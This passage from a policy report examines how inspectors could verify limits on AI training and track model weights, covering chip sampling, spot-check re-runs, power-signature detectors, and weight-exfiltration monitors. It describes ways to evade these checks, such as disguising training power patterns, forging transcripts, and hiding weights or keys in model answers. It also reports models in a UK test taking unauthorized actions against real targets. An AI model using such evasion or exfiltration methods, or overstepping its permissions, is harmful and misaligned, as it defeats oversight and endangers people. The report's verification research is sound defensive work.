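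3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to produce the matching copy and a transcript that explains how the model reached that state.
4. Inspectors test the transcript by repeating short segments of the training. They start from one saved version, feed in the recorded data and see whether they arrive close to the next saved version.

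A genuine transcript would reveal how much computation the run used and what data and methods the developer chose, so the scheme could support rules on all three.

The number of chips to inspect follows from the same reasoning as the sampling of plutonium cans. Let q be the share of chips that took part in the run, f the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day, and T the number of days between inspections. If β is the chance of a miss that inspectors will accept, they must check this many chips:

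n = ln β ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

Shavit suggests one snapshot every ten days, so that after 30 days about 95% of the chips involved would hold at least one. A computation of 10^24 FLOP spread over 30 days occupies about 965 H100s. If these are at a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors have to examine about 250 chips for a 90% chance of finding evidence. If they could be anywhere among 40 million H100s, roughly the world's computing capacity today, inspectors would have to examine about 100,000 a month. These figures strictly apply to a run of twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before the total passes 10^24 FLOP is not evidence of a violation.

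Shavit assumed that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, and concluded that 232 inspectors would be enough worldwide, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He used a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a stock of 10 million chips. With MIRI's lower limit and today's larger stock, the same method gives about 1,200 inspectors. That is still not an absurd number for an industry of this size, but it will rise as more chips are sold.

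The more serious problems are technical. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and a government with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat them, so Shavit also wants physical inspections. Scientists also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modeling, which the chip's software cannot reliably distinguish from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first, so the system would guarantee only that nobody had broken the rules on the remaining ones.

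### Re-running a sample of the work

Repeating an entire training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat a few segments that the developer could not predict. If a developer has fabricated a share s of the segments, the chance that k random checks all miss the fabrication is about (1 − s)^k. Inspectors need to repeat 29 segments for a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% fabricated, according to *SciCheck* (2026), which tests this kind of spot-check. By the same formula, they would need to repeat 299 if the run were 1% fabricated.

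In the experiment, inspectors made only ten checks per run. The random draws missed every fabricated segment in 47% of runs, although the exact probability was 30%, and these misses account for 21 of the 22 forgeries that passed. In the other, inspectors drew a segment where training had stopped after 35 of 50 steps, and the result was close enough to pass. The models were also so small that repeating 29 segments took between one and four seconds. The forgery was crude, because the forger submitted the same model as the start and end of each fake segment, so anyone who repeated the segment would see that the model should have changed.

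A government could put much more effort into a forgery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods, including transcripts that join pieces of different runs and training code that only copies finished weights out of the supposed data. Inspectors could require a random starting point and a random order for the data. They could also check whether each saved version has memorized the examples it was just trained on, as a model in training normally does.

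These defenses make forgery harder, but nobody has proved that they make it impossible, and researchers have broken earlier versions of the method. The defenses also work poorly for some kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its successful attempts at tasks. It often generates its own training data during the run, so inspectors cannot fix the order of that data in advance.

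Few developers would hand their weights and data to foreign inspectors. Shavit, and Baker and colleagues, therefore propose doing the re-running in a small, isolated data center that both sides trust. The inspectors would secure the machines, and the developer would control what information left the building, ideally no more than a pass or a fail. The data center would be difficult to equip because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Inspectors may need the same model of chip that the developer used, possibly from a supplier they suspect of working with the developer's government.

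### Accounting for all of a cluster's time

An authentic transcript of one run doesn't show that there was no other run. To rule that out, Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, which is the closest thing in AI to a material balance:

unexplained chip-days = chip-days available − chip-days needed for verified work

Inspectors can establish the first quantity from the number of chips and the hours they were switched on. The second is harder to establish because it depends on how efficiently the operator used the chips. Baker and colleagues report that efficiency can range from less than 1% of a chip's peak speed to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers.

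Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s declares 10^26 FLOP of permitted work in a month. If the chips average 40% of their peak throughput, this work takes 2.9 million chip-days, nearly all of the site's 3 million. But if the operator's engineers have raised the average to 45% without disclosing it, the same work takes about 2.6 million. The difference is more than 320,000 chip-days, enough for 11 prohibited runs of 10^24 FLOP.

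Baker and colleagues suggest ways to narrow the gap. Inspectors could assume that the operator is as efficient as the best known engineers, but an honest operator with less skill would then appear to have time unaccounted for. They could estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use, or compare each chip's pattern of power use with the pattern its declared work should produce. Spot-checks would help catch an operator who invented work to fill the time.

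Even so, compute accounting has the same weakness as plutonium accounting at Rokkasho. At a very large facility, a small percentage error can hide more than the amount inspectors need to detect. Baker and colleagues accept this limit and design their system to detect violations involving thousands of chips over several months. A run at MIRI's threshold needs 1,000 chips for one month, which is too small for the system to detect reliably.

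### Telling training from inference

Inspectors have an easier task at a site that is allowed only to run finished models (inference). They need to find out only whether anyone is training a model, not exactly what the chips are computing. Training is recognizable because the chips calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference is less regular because it depends on when users send requests.

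*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports 23.4 hours of current measurements from a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar, and then tried to hide AI training from it in five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

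These results are excellent, but they come from a single chip and a small model. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 270,000 a day, so they would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. The rate itself is also uncertain because it is based on only one false alarm. Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adjusts the disguise to evade it.

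The detector also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 windows used to set the alarm level, the alarm no longer went off for a training run that shared the chip with inference. It didn't go off during permitted work either, so inspectors would have had no sign of a problem. They would need to control the chip closely while making the recordings.

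Two earlier experiments from 2026, which Kimpson summarizes, showed a detector examples of both training and inference, which is the more usual approach. Gargiulo and Kulp measured a chip's current and reached 97% accuracy on types of model the detector had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own sensors, which a treaty inspector might not trust, and reached 98% across nine types of chip. Detection fell against some unfamiliar disguises, to as low as 48% in the first study and 43% in the second, although Gargiulo and Kulp raised it to at least 98% with a separate test that checks for each update to the model.

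A sensor on every chip would be expensive, and a single meter for a whole building would be much more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that takes two or more readings a second. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. Of the eight disguises tested, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked well. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs, with a 0.1% false alarm rate. In small-scale tests, this disguise also forced the developer to use 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

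The most useful finding here may be how much a cheater must give up to hide a run, since a treaty can deter cheating by making it less worthwhile. But the data came from a simulation in which the hidden run used about 90% of the power available for AI work, and smaller training jobs counted as normal background. The results therefore provide little evidence about detecting a prohibited run that uses 1% of a large site. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

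Inspectors would need instruments inside the site or at its power connection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, explains that a training run's distinctive traffic stays on the data center's internal network. The operator can disconnect that network from outside networks or generate electricity on site, which leaves a distant observer with little to measure.

Devices on the internal network could record what the chips send one another, and inspectors could compare a sample with the declared work. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single connection could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the devices would have to discard nearly everything. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from the remaining data what program the chips were running.

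A simpler option is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing an inference site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors could check much of this by looking at the cables. However, a group of 128 H100s could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months, so this method suits a higher threshold than MIRI's.

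### People who would know

A large training run is hard to keep secret from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Any of these contributors, or the people who built and maintained the data centers, might have noticed a violation.

An agreement could make it easier for such people to come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, part of what their employer has declared. They also suggest giving employees regular in-person meetings with inspectors, so that managers cannot easily identify who has complained. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. These measures could start almost immediately, unlike most of the technical methods. They work less well against a small, carefully chosen team, and teams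 may shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

Resident inspectors would mainly protect the other verification measures, because nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Someone in the building every day can notice new cables, broken seals or a disconnected meter. MIRI's draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips at first, because hardware secure enough to replace inspectors does not exist yet.

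AI companies already work with outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research have both tested models for OpenAI and other developers. Baker and colleagues also mention a pilot program in which the UK AI Security Institute used chips' security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

These arrangements may show how outsiders can work around trade secrets, but the evaluators have much less authority than treaty inspectors would need. They take part at a company's invitation and have no mandate to search for a project the company's government might be running elsewhere. The IAEA can require a state to submit an itemized list of its nuclear material. Krawec (2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*) considers a similar list of data center hardware unlikely in the near term because no international body has the power to demand one.

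### How the layers cover one another

Since every method has a known weakness, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers: security features in the chips, network devices, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer, with some supporting measures, is supposed to help inspectors confirm four things: that declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that no other work took place at declared sites, and that no undeclared sites exist.

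The table shows how one measure could make up for the failure of another.

| Measure | How it could fail | What inspectors could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Records inside the chip | A government breaks the chip's security | Power sensors and network devices outside the chip |
| Power sensors | The operator claims that the power went to work it never did | Re-running a sample of the declared work |
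| Re-running | The developer forges a transcript | Compute accounting, which limits the spare computing available for making a forgery |
| All monitoring at declared sites | The run takes place at a secret site | Chip registries, intelligence and whistleblowers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A small, loyal team keeps the secret | The technical measures |

A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of the four tasks inspectors do worst, so having several good ways to monitor declared sites is of little use if nobody is looking for secret ones. Within any single task, though, extra layers can help a great deal. Three independent layers, each with a 50% chance of catching a violation, would together have an 87.5% chance of catching it.

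The six layers are less independent than that calculation requires. Inspectors would probably analyze data from the network devices and the power sensors in the same trusted data center, so a flaw there could undermine both. If AI reduced the number of people involved in a training run, it would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

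Researchers have tested power monitoring on single chips and in simulation, and spot-checks on small models. But Shavit's snapshots, the network devices, the shared data center and compute accounting for a whole site are still mostly designs. A government that wanted to verify a training limit in early 2027 would have to rely largely on physical inspections, simple power meters and people willing to talk.

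### Training across many sites

Monitoring large data centers catches fewer training runs if developers can train models without such centers. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually share a building. Newer methods, such as the DiLoCo family, let separate groups of chips take many steps on their own and combine results only occasionally, so the connections between groups can be much slower.

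A group of 16 H100s is small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. Twenty such groups could together complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three months if they lost no efficiency. Each group would use around 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building or small factory. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that use more than 100 kilowatts, and each group would use far less than that.

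Spreading out the work is much less helpful for hiding a very large run. To finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s, or 2,000 groups of 16. Someone would have to buy, install and maintain all of them, and slow connections would probably waste some of their capacity. Distributed training therefore raises the size of the smallest run that inspectors can expect to detect, but for now it doesn't make the largest runs easy to hide.

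### More ability from less training

Compute is a weaker proxy for dangerous ability if developers can substitute other methods for it, and they have found several ways to get more ability from the same amount of training.

One way to improve a model's performance despite a limit on training FLOP is to use more computation after training. A model that works through a problem at length before answering can solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, without any change to its weights. This computation counts as inference, so the limit does not cover it. An agreement could limit inference too, but that would restrict the ordinary use of AI by businesses and the public.

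Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. For much of the run, the model produces attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer updates the weights in between. An agreement would have to specify whether the attempts count toward the limit. Kimpson's recordings did not include this kind of training, so it is unclear how well the power detectors would recognize it.

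Better algorithms are probably the greatest threat to a fixed threshold. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a developer could after about 15 months match DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, without exceeding MIRI's limit. If they cut it by 90% each year, this would take about seven months.

Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their proposed limit will be more capable, possibly much more capable, by the time an agreement comes into force. So it is risky to assume that a threshold negotiated over several years will still hold models to the same level of capability when it takes effect.

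### Moving the threshold

Supporters of thresholds reply that governments can revise them. MIRI's draft allows this and would also restrict research into better algorithms, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. These restrictions might slow the problem down, but inspectors would then have to find research that a few people could do on a small number of chips, which is even harder to detect than a training run.

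Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, which would make inspection harder. By Shavit's formula, each tenfold cut would require inspectors to examine about ten times as many chips. A cluster of 16 H100s could exceed a limit of 10^23 FLOP in six months. Governments would eventually have to monitor university laboratories and perhaps gaming computers.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular ability forever. They would instead use verification to monitor the most advanced projects, so that governments understand new dangers and can prepare defenses before others catch up. The largest runs should remain the easiest to detect, and new abilities are most likely to appear in them first. This seems to be the best argument for tracking computation, and it holds even if the threshold isn't exactly right. But governments would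 have to act on the warning quickly, because once a dangerous model exists, its owner can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than the training required.

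## Whether model weights can be tracked at all

When training ends, the developer has a file containing the model's weights, the numbers that RAND, an American research institute, describes as encoding the model's core capabilities. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but anyone who obtains the file can run the model at once, or train it a little further to change how it behaves. Inspectors could therefore know where every large cluster is and what it has trained without knowing who has the model.

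### How large the file is

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A drive that size fits in a pocket. Sending the file over a network takes:

transfer time = file size ÷ connection speed

A link that carries 10 billion bits per second moves a terabyte (8 trillion bits) in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Owners can often store each weight in half a byte without making the model much worse, which halves the time.

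| Outgoing speed | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 116 days | 58 days |

The lower rows show why security engineers limit how fast data can leave a building. If a theft takes weeks rather than minutes, the staff have time to notice and react.

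An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the full terabyte with some memory left for running the model. A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP would need 2,000 times as many chips. Under MIRI's 16-chip limit, a state could therefore legally run a stolen model of this size on chips that no inspector visits.

An agreement might require inspectors to check that a declared model is the one being run, that its weights have not left a site, that no second copy exists, and that a copy has been deleted. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

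### Confirming which model is running

Baker and colleagues give the example of an agreement that lets a state deploy a powerful model widely only after the model passes safety tests. The state could submit a harmless model for testing and then deploy a different one.

Inspectors could compare a hash of the tested file with a hash of the file on the operator's servers. If the hashes match, the files are identical, but the chips may still be running a different one. Inspectors learn very little from a mismatch, because the operator may have changed only one weight out of a trillion.

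Attestation could fill this gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the signed reports chips produce during the safety test with those they produce in everyday use, so inspectors would not need to see the weights. Current chips may not be secure enough for this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says experts disagree about when hardware checks good enough for rival states could be ready, with some estimating two years and tens of millions of dollars and others thinking it is impossible.

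A third method, comparing outputs, doesn't require inspectors to trust the operator's chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights determine how likely each token is, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator records the prompt, the seed and the answer, inspectors can run the declared model on their own machines and check whether it would have picked the same tokens.

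Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Because results vary slightly between chips, the method estimates how likely the declared model was to produce each token instead of requiring an exact match. In related work they describe, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether an operator had substituted a compressed version of the model. The check also takes less chip time than generating the answer, because a chip typically processes finished text three to ten times faster than it generates new text.

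The alternatives are weaker or much slower. Cryptographers can prove, without revealing the weights, that a model produced an answer, but for a model the size of Llama 2, released in 2023, the proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Inspectors could ask for a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, but an operator could produce the text some other way, feed it through the declared model and submit the resulting fingerprint.

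Output comparison requires giving inspectors the weights so they can repeat the work. The operator would have to send a copy to a data center that both sides trust, which would give thieves another place to attack. The method also covers only the answers that the operator submits, so finding a secret second service would depend on accounting for the rest of the chips' time.

### Keeping weights inside a site

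Many rules about how AI is used would require inspectors to know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and monitor that data center closely.

Developers already do some of this to prevent theft. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described limiting outgoing bandwidth and requiring two people to authorize certain actions. Its August 2026 report listed ten controls, including restrictions on where staff may store the weights and which programs may run, according to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

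A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for the model's answers. One megabyte per second is 86 gigabytes a day, and Rinberg and colleagues note that AI services often handle hundreds. A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between equally natural words according to a code. Outgoing traffic of about a terabyte a day could carry out a one-terabyte model in roughly a day.

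Comparing outputs helps here too, because an answer with a hidden message differs slightly from what the model would otherwise have written. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests on a model with 30 billion weights, their check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days.

A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), describes a method that lets a monitor check after every response without accumulating false alarms. Some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token still went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to move a terabyte, which would take nine months at a service that writes a trillion tokens a day. By then the model might be out of date. But a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would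 need only the encryption key, which is 256 bits long and could be sent in fewer than 9,000 tokens.

All of these defenses assume that the company running the data center wants to keep the weights inside. Under a treaty, the government being inspected might take the weights out itself, for example by having someone carry them out on a drive. Inspectors would have to control every outgoing cable and search everyone who left, starting before training finished.

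### Ruling out a second copy

Copying a file of model weights doesn't change its size, contents or hash, so inspecting the file cannot show whether another copy exists. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store has 8 kg less, and inspectors can look for the loss. Copying weights causes no loss, so this kind of material balance is impossible for them.

Computers can log each time a file is read, but the operator controls the logs, and normal use of a model involves many reads. A data center with 100,000 H100s could run more than 6,000 copies of a one-terabyte model at once, each on 16 chips. There would also be backups and copies at other sites, so even an honest company might struggle to list every copy.

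The best available evidence would be a complete history of the file. The developer would train the model on secure hardware that encrypts the weights whenever they leave a chip and never reveals the key. Someone could still copy the encrypted file but couldn't use it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends developing hardware specifically to protect weights where the security features of current chips are not enough.

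This is the digital version of continuity of knowledge, but it is more fragile. Inspectors can measure plutonium again after a seal breaks, but if the protection around a set of weights lapses for an hour, no later measurement can show whether someone copied them. The method also does not cover models trained before the hardware was available, which currently includes all models.

A thief can also keep an encrypted file until someone finds a way to decrypt it. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes this strategy, known as "harvest now, decrypt later", as a growing concern after AI companies discovered weaknesses in some current encryption.

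Inspectors may find it easier to identify a copy that is in use. Developers can train a model to respond to certain prompts in an unusual way, or put a distinctive pattern in its weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model descends from another. These methods might show that a suspicious service is running a stolen model. They cannot locate a copy stored on a drive in a safe, and making them survive changes to the model is an unsolved problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

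### Confirming deletion

Inspectors can confirm that a particular drive no longer holds a model's weights. They can watch a machine shred it, or they can fill it with random data and read it all back. If every bit comes back and the drive has no hidden capacity, it has no room left for the weights. If the weights are encrypted, destroying the only key would have the same effect as erasing them.

But all of this is evidence about only one drive or one key. A government could delete a model in front of inspectors and restore it from a backup the next day, much as a state could destroy its bacterial cultures and keep a frozen sample. Supervised deletion is nearly worthless on its own for disarming an unwilling state, but it is still useful when the owner wants the model gone, since it leaves fewer copies for others to steal.

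### Hosted and released models

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. A government can therefore cut off users' access by ordering the developer to withdraw the model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1.

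No order could do the same for an open-weight model. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4, The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Anyone who downloaded the file can keep it, whatever Mistral or the French government decides later. Hosting sites can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but others may already have saved it or posted it elsewhere. Developers also can't make users install a safer version.

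Released models also spread quickly through the economy. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, and warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs were concerned about dependence on China, but a treaty banning a model already in wide use would face the same difficulty.

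A ban on releasing certain models would be easy to verify, because publishing a file is a public act. But detection would come too late to reverse the violation, so any rule about open-weight models would have to apply before release, for example by requiring tests and advance notice.

### Copying the ability without the file

A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without taking its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model only approximates the original, but it costs far less than developing a leading model from scratch.

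Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities*, Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described such efforts by foreign entities as "deliberate" and "industrial-scale". The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which considers itself the victim, and they don't show how much each rival gained.

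Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent distillation, because it uses the answers that the service exists to provide. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires about 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the copying model. Even at 100 kilobytes each, those transcripts would total one gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the weights.

Training limits might also miss distillation. Those transcripts would contain about 250 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, so training an existing trillion-weight model on all the transcripts would take 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

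Developers have some defenses against distillation. Anthropic shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text that its model writes between actions. When the company trained other models on the altered transcripts, those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust". Developers can also close suspicious accounts. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is harder to stop a rival from buying conversations that other customers have already had.

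For an arms control agreement, lost safeguards may matter more than lost revenue. Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep substantial abilities while losing some of the original's safeguards. Inspectors comparing its weights with the original's would find that they differ.

### How well companies protect weights now

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is limited evidence that no theft has occurred, because the owner of a copied file still has the file and may not notice the theft, and a government that stole one would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

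RAND's scale for weight security has five levels. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. At level 4 it can stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and at level 5 it could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations too. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the security reviews, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems.

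Anthropic's objection may be fair, but its own August report reaches a similar conclusion. The company does not claim to protect its weights against sophisticated insiders or governments with previously unknown hacking methods, and it believes no other leading developer can do so either. In June, *Closing the AI Security Gap* also put the leading companies at roughly level 3.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It is using more data centers, some with weaker security than others, and better AI models are helping attackers. Its defenses against distillation may also make theft more attractive, since a rival that can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more reason to steal the weights.

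An incident in April 2026 shows why theft of a model's weights would be much worse than unauthorized use. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They had access for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out. If they had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

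If China can steal an American model, inspectors can't determine who has it from an American declaration, even an accurate one. A treaty that let only certain countries hold certain models would depend on defenses that the developers don't think are good enough.

### How far weights resemble pathogens

Model weights have more in common with bacteria than with plutonium. One small sample is enough to produce a large stock, stealing it leaves no sign in the original, and destroying the known stock does little to prove that no other copies exist. Weights can also be copied faster than bacteria grow, and every copy is exact.

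However, most of the differences help inspectors. Weights don't occur in nature, so a copy of a particular model must have come from its developer. They are also much larger than the information needed to make some pathogens. A terabyte of weights is roughly half a billion times larger than the genetic sequence of poliovirus, which would fit in about 2 kilobytes. Limiting the rate of outgoing data can therefore delay the theft of a model for months, but it would not protect a short sequence.

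Developers can also encrypt weights, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. There is no practical equivalent for a vial of bacteria.

Weights can't be used without chips. This is probably the most useful difference for an agreement, though how much it helps depends on the danger. Someone who wanted a model's help with a single weapon might need only one copy, running on 16 chips that nobody would notice. A government that wanted a million copies to do research or attack computer networks would need far more chips, and inspectors would have a much better chance of finding them.

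Finally, a pathogen can spread from person to person without help, while someone has to copy a model, though this may change. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with AI models that had internet access and some or all of their usual safeguards removed. In ten runs, a model took unauthorized action against real targets. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It wasn't trying to copy itself, but models that can break into other people's computers may eventually be able to copy themselves there.

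### What to track in place of weights

An agreement could still set rules about weights, but inspectors would have to check most of them indirectly. They have several options:

| What inspectors could track | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | That a new model is coming, before the file exists | Distilled models and small improvements to existing ones |
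| Chips that run models | How many copies a state could run at once | A few copies on a small cluster |
| Hosted models at declared sites | That the tested model is the one customers use | Copies elsewhere |
| Plans to release weights | Whether a model has passed agreed tests first | Leaks and secret transfers |
| Security at sites that hold weights | How difficult theft would be | Copies made before the inspection, or with the owner's help |

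The first option has the best timing, because a government can't prevent a model from existing once it has been trained. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would confirm that they had done so before granting access. After training, inspectors would do better to monitor the chips than to search for the weights.

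Security inspections are the most neglected of these options. An agreement could require level 4 protection for the most capable models, and outside experts could test a site's defenses without reading the weights. Each government would have a selfish reason to cooperate because it wants to keep its models from the others, but it might still refuse to let a rival's experts look for weaknesses.

None of this would let inspectors certify that a state does not have a particular model. Negotiators should therefore assume that any leaked or released model is permanently available, at least to governments, and focus on limiting how many copies a state can run and what it trains next.

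## How the five objects compare as targets for verification

All five objects are dual use, so finding one doesn't prove a violation. The table compares them on seven properties that affect how well inspectors can track them.

The last two rows use ratings of distinguishability and integration from political science. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated nuclear technology, biotechnology and semiconductors in *Dual Use Deception*, and the table applies their semiconductor rating to AI chips. The ratings for training runs and weights follow Hickey (2024), who applied both measures to general-purpose AI models in *The GPT Dilemma*.

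| | Fissile material | Biological agents and equipment | AI chips | Training run | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | High: few plants can make it | Low: many agents live in nature, and many companies use the equipment | High at the factory, lower after years of unrecorded sales | High only for the largest runs | None once the file is public |
| Physical signature | Radiation, and particles that remain after work stops | Little that ordinary laboratories lack | Power use and cooling at large sites | A rhythm in power use that ends with the run | None for a stored file |
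| Usable threshold | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | None | A number of H100-equivalents | A number of FLOP, which better algorithms erode | None |
| Copying or growth | None | Some bacteria double every half hour | None | Anyone with the code, data and chips can repeat it | Exact copies in minutes or hours |
| Time from violation to danger | 1–3 weeks for separated material, up to a year for natural uranium | Days to grow a stock, longer to make a weapon | None if the owner has a dangerous model, otherwise the length of a training run | Hours to months, depending on the number of chips | The time it takes to load the file |
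| Distinguishability | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Integration | Low | Low in the armed forces, high in the economy | High | High | High |

The rows on thresholds and copying go together: bacteria and weights, which are the easiest to multiply, have no usable threshold.

Fissile material does worse on warning time than on most other properties. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have weapon parts in little more than a week, while a state that hid chips would normally still have to train a model. But it could skip the training if it already had the weights of a dangerous model, so the value of tracking chips depends partly on how well developers protect their weights.

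Distinguishability is low for all five objects, so it can't explain why inspectors have had more success with nuclear material than with biology. Integration might explain it, because nuclear technology is the only one of the five rated low on integration throughout.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Inspectors looking for banned weapons at a military base may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem mathematically. In the model, one state could arm in secret, and another wants to be confident that it isn't.

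Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and k the cost of trying. G is how much better off the cheating state would be if it succeeded than if its rival caught and punished it. S is the value that the two states would lose if the deal collapsed, and the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the model's discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating when:

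(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, either because monitors detect the attempt or because it succeeds and everyone can see the result. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors need at least a 22% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, that minimum rises to about 63%. Inspectors therefore need better access when a violation can become dangerous quickly.

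This inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because the monitoring state may learn so much from inspections that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement will work. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

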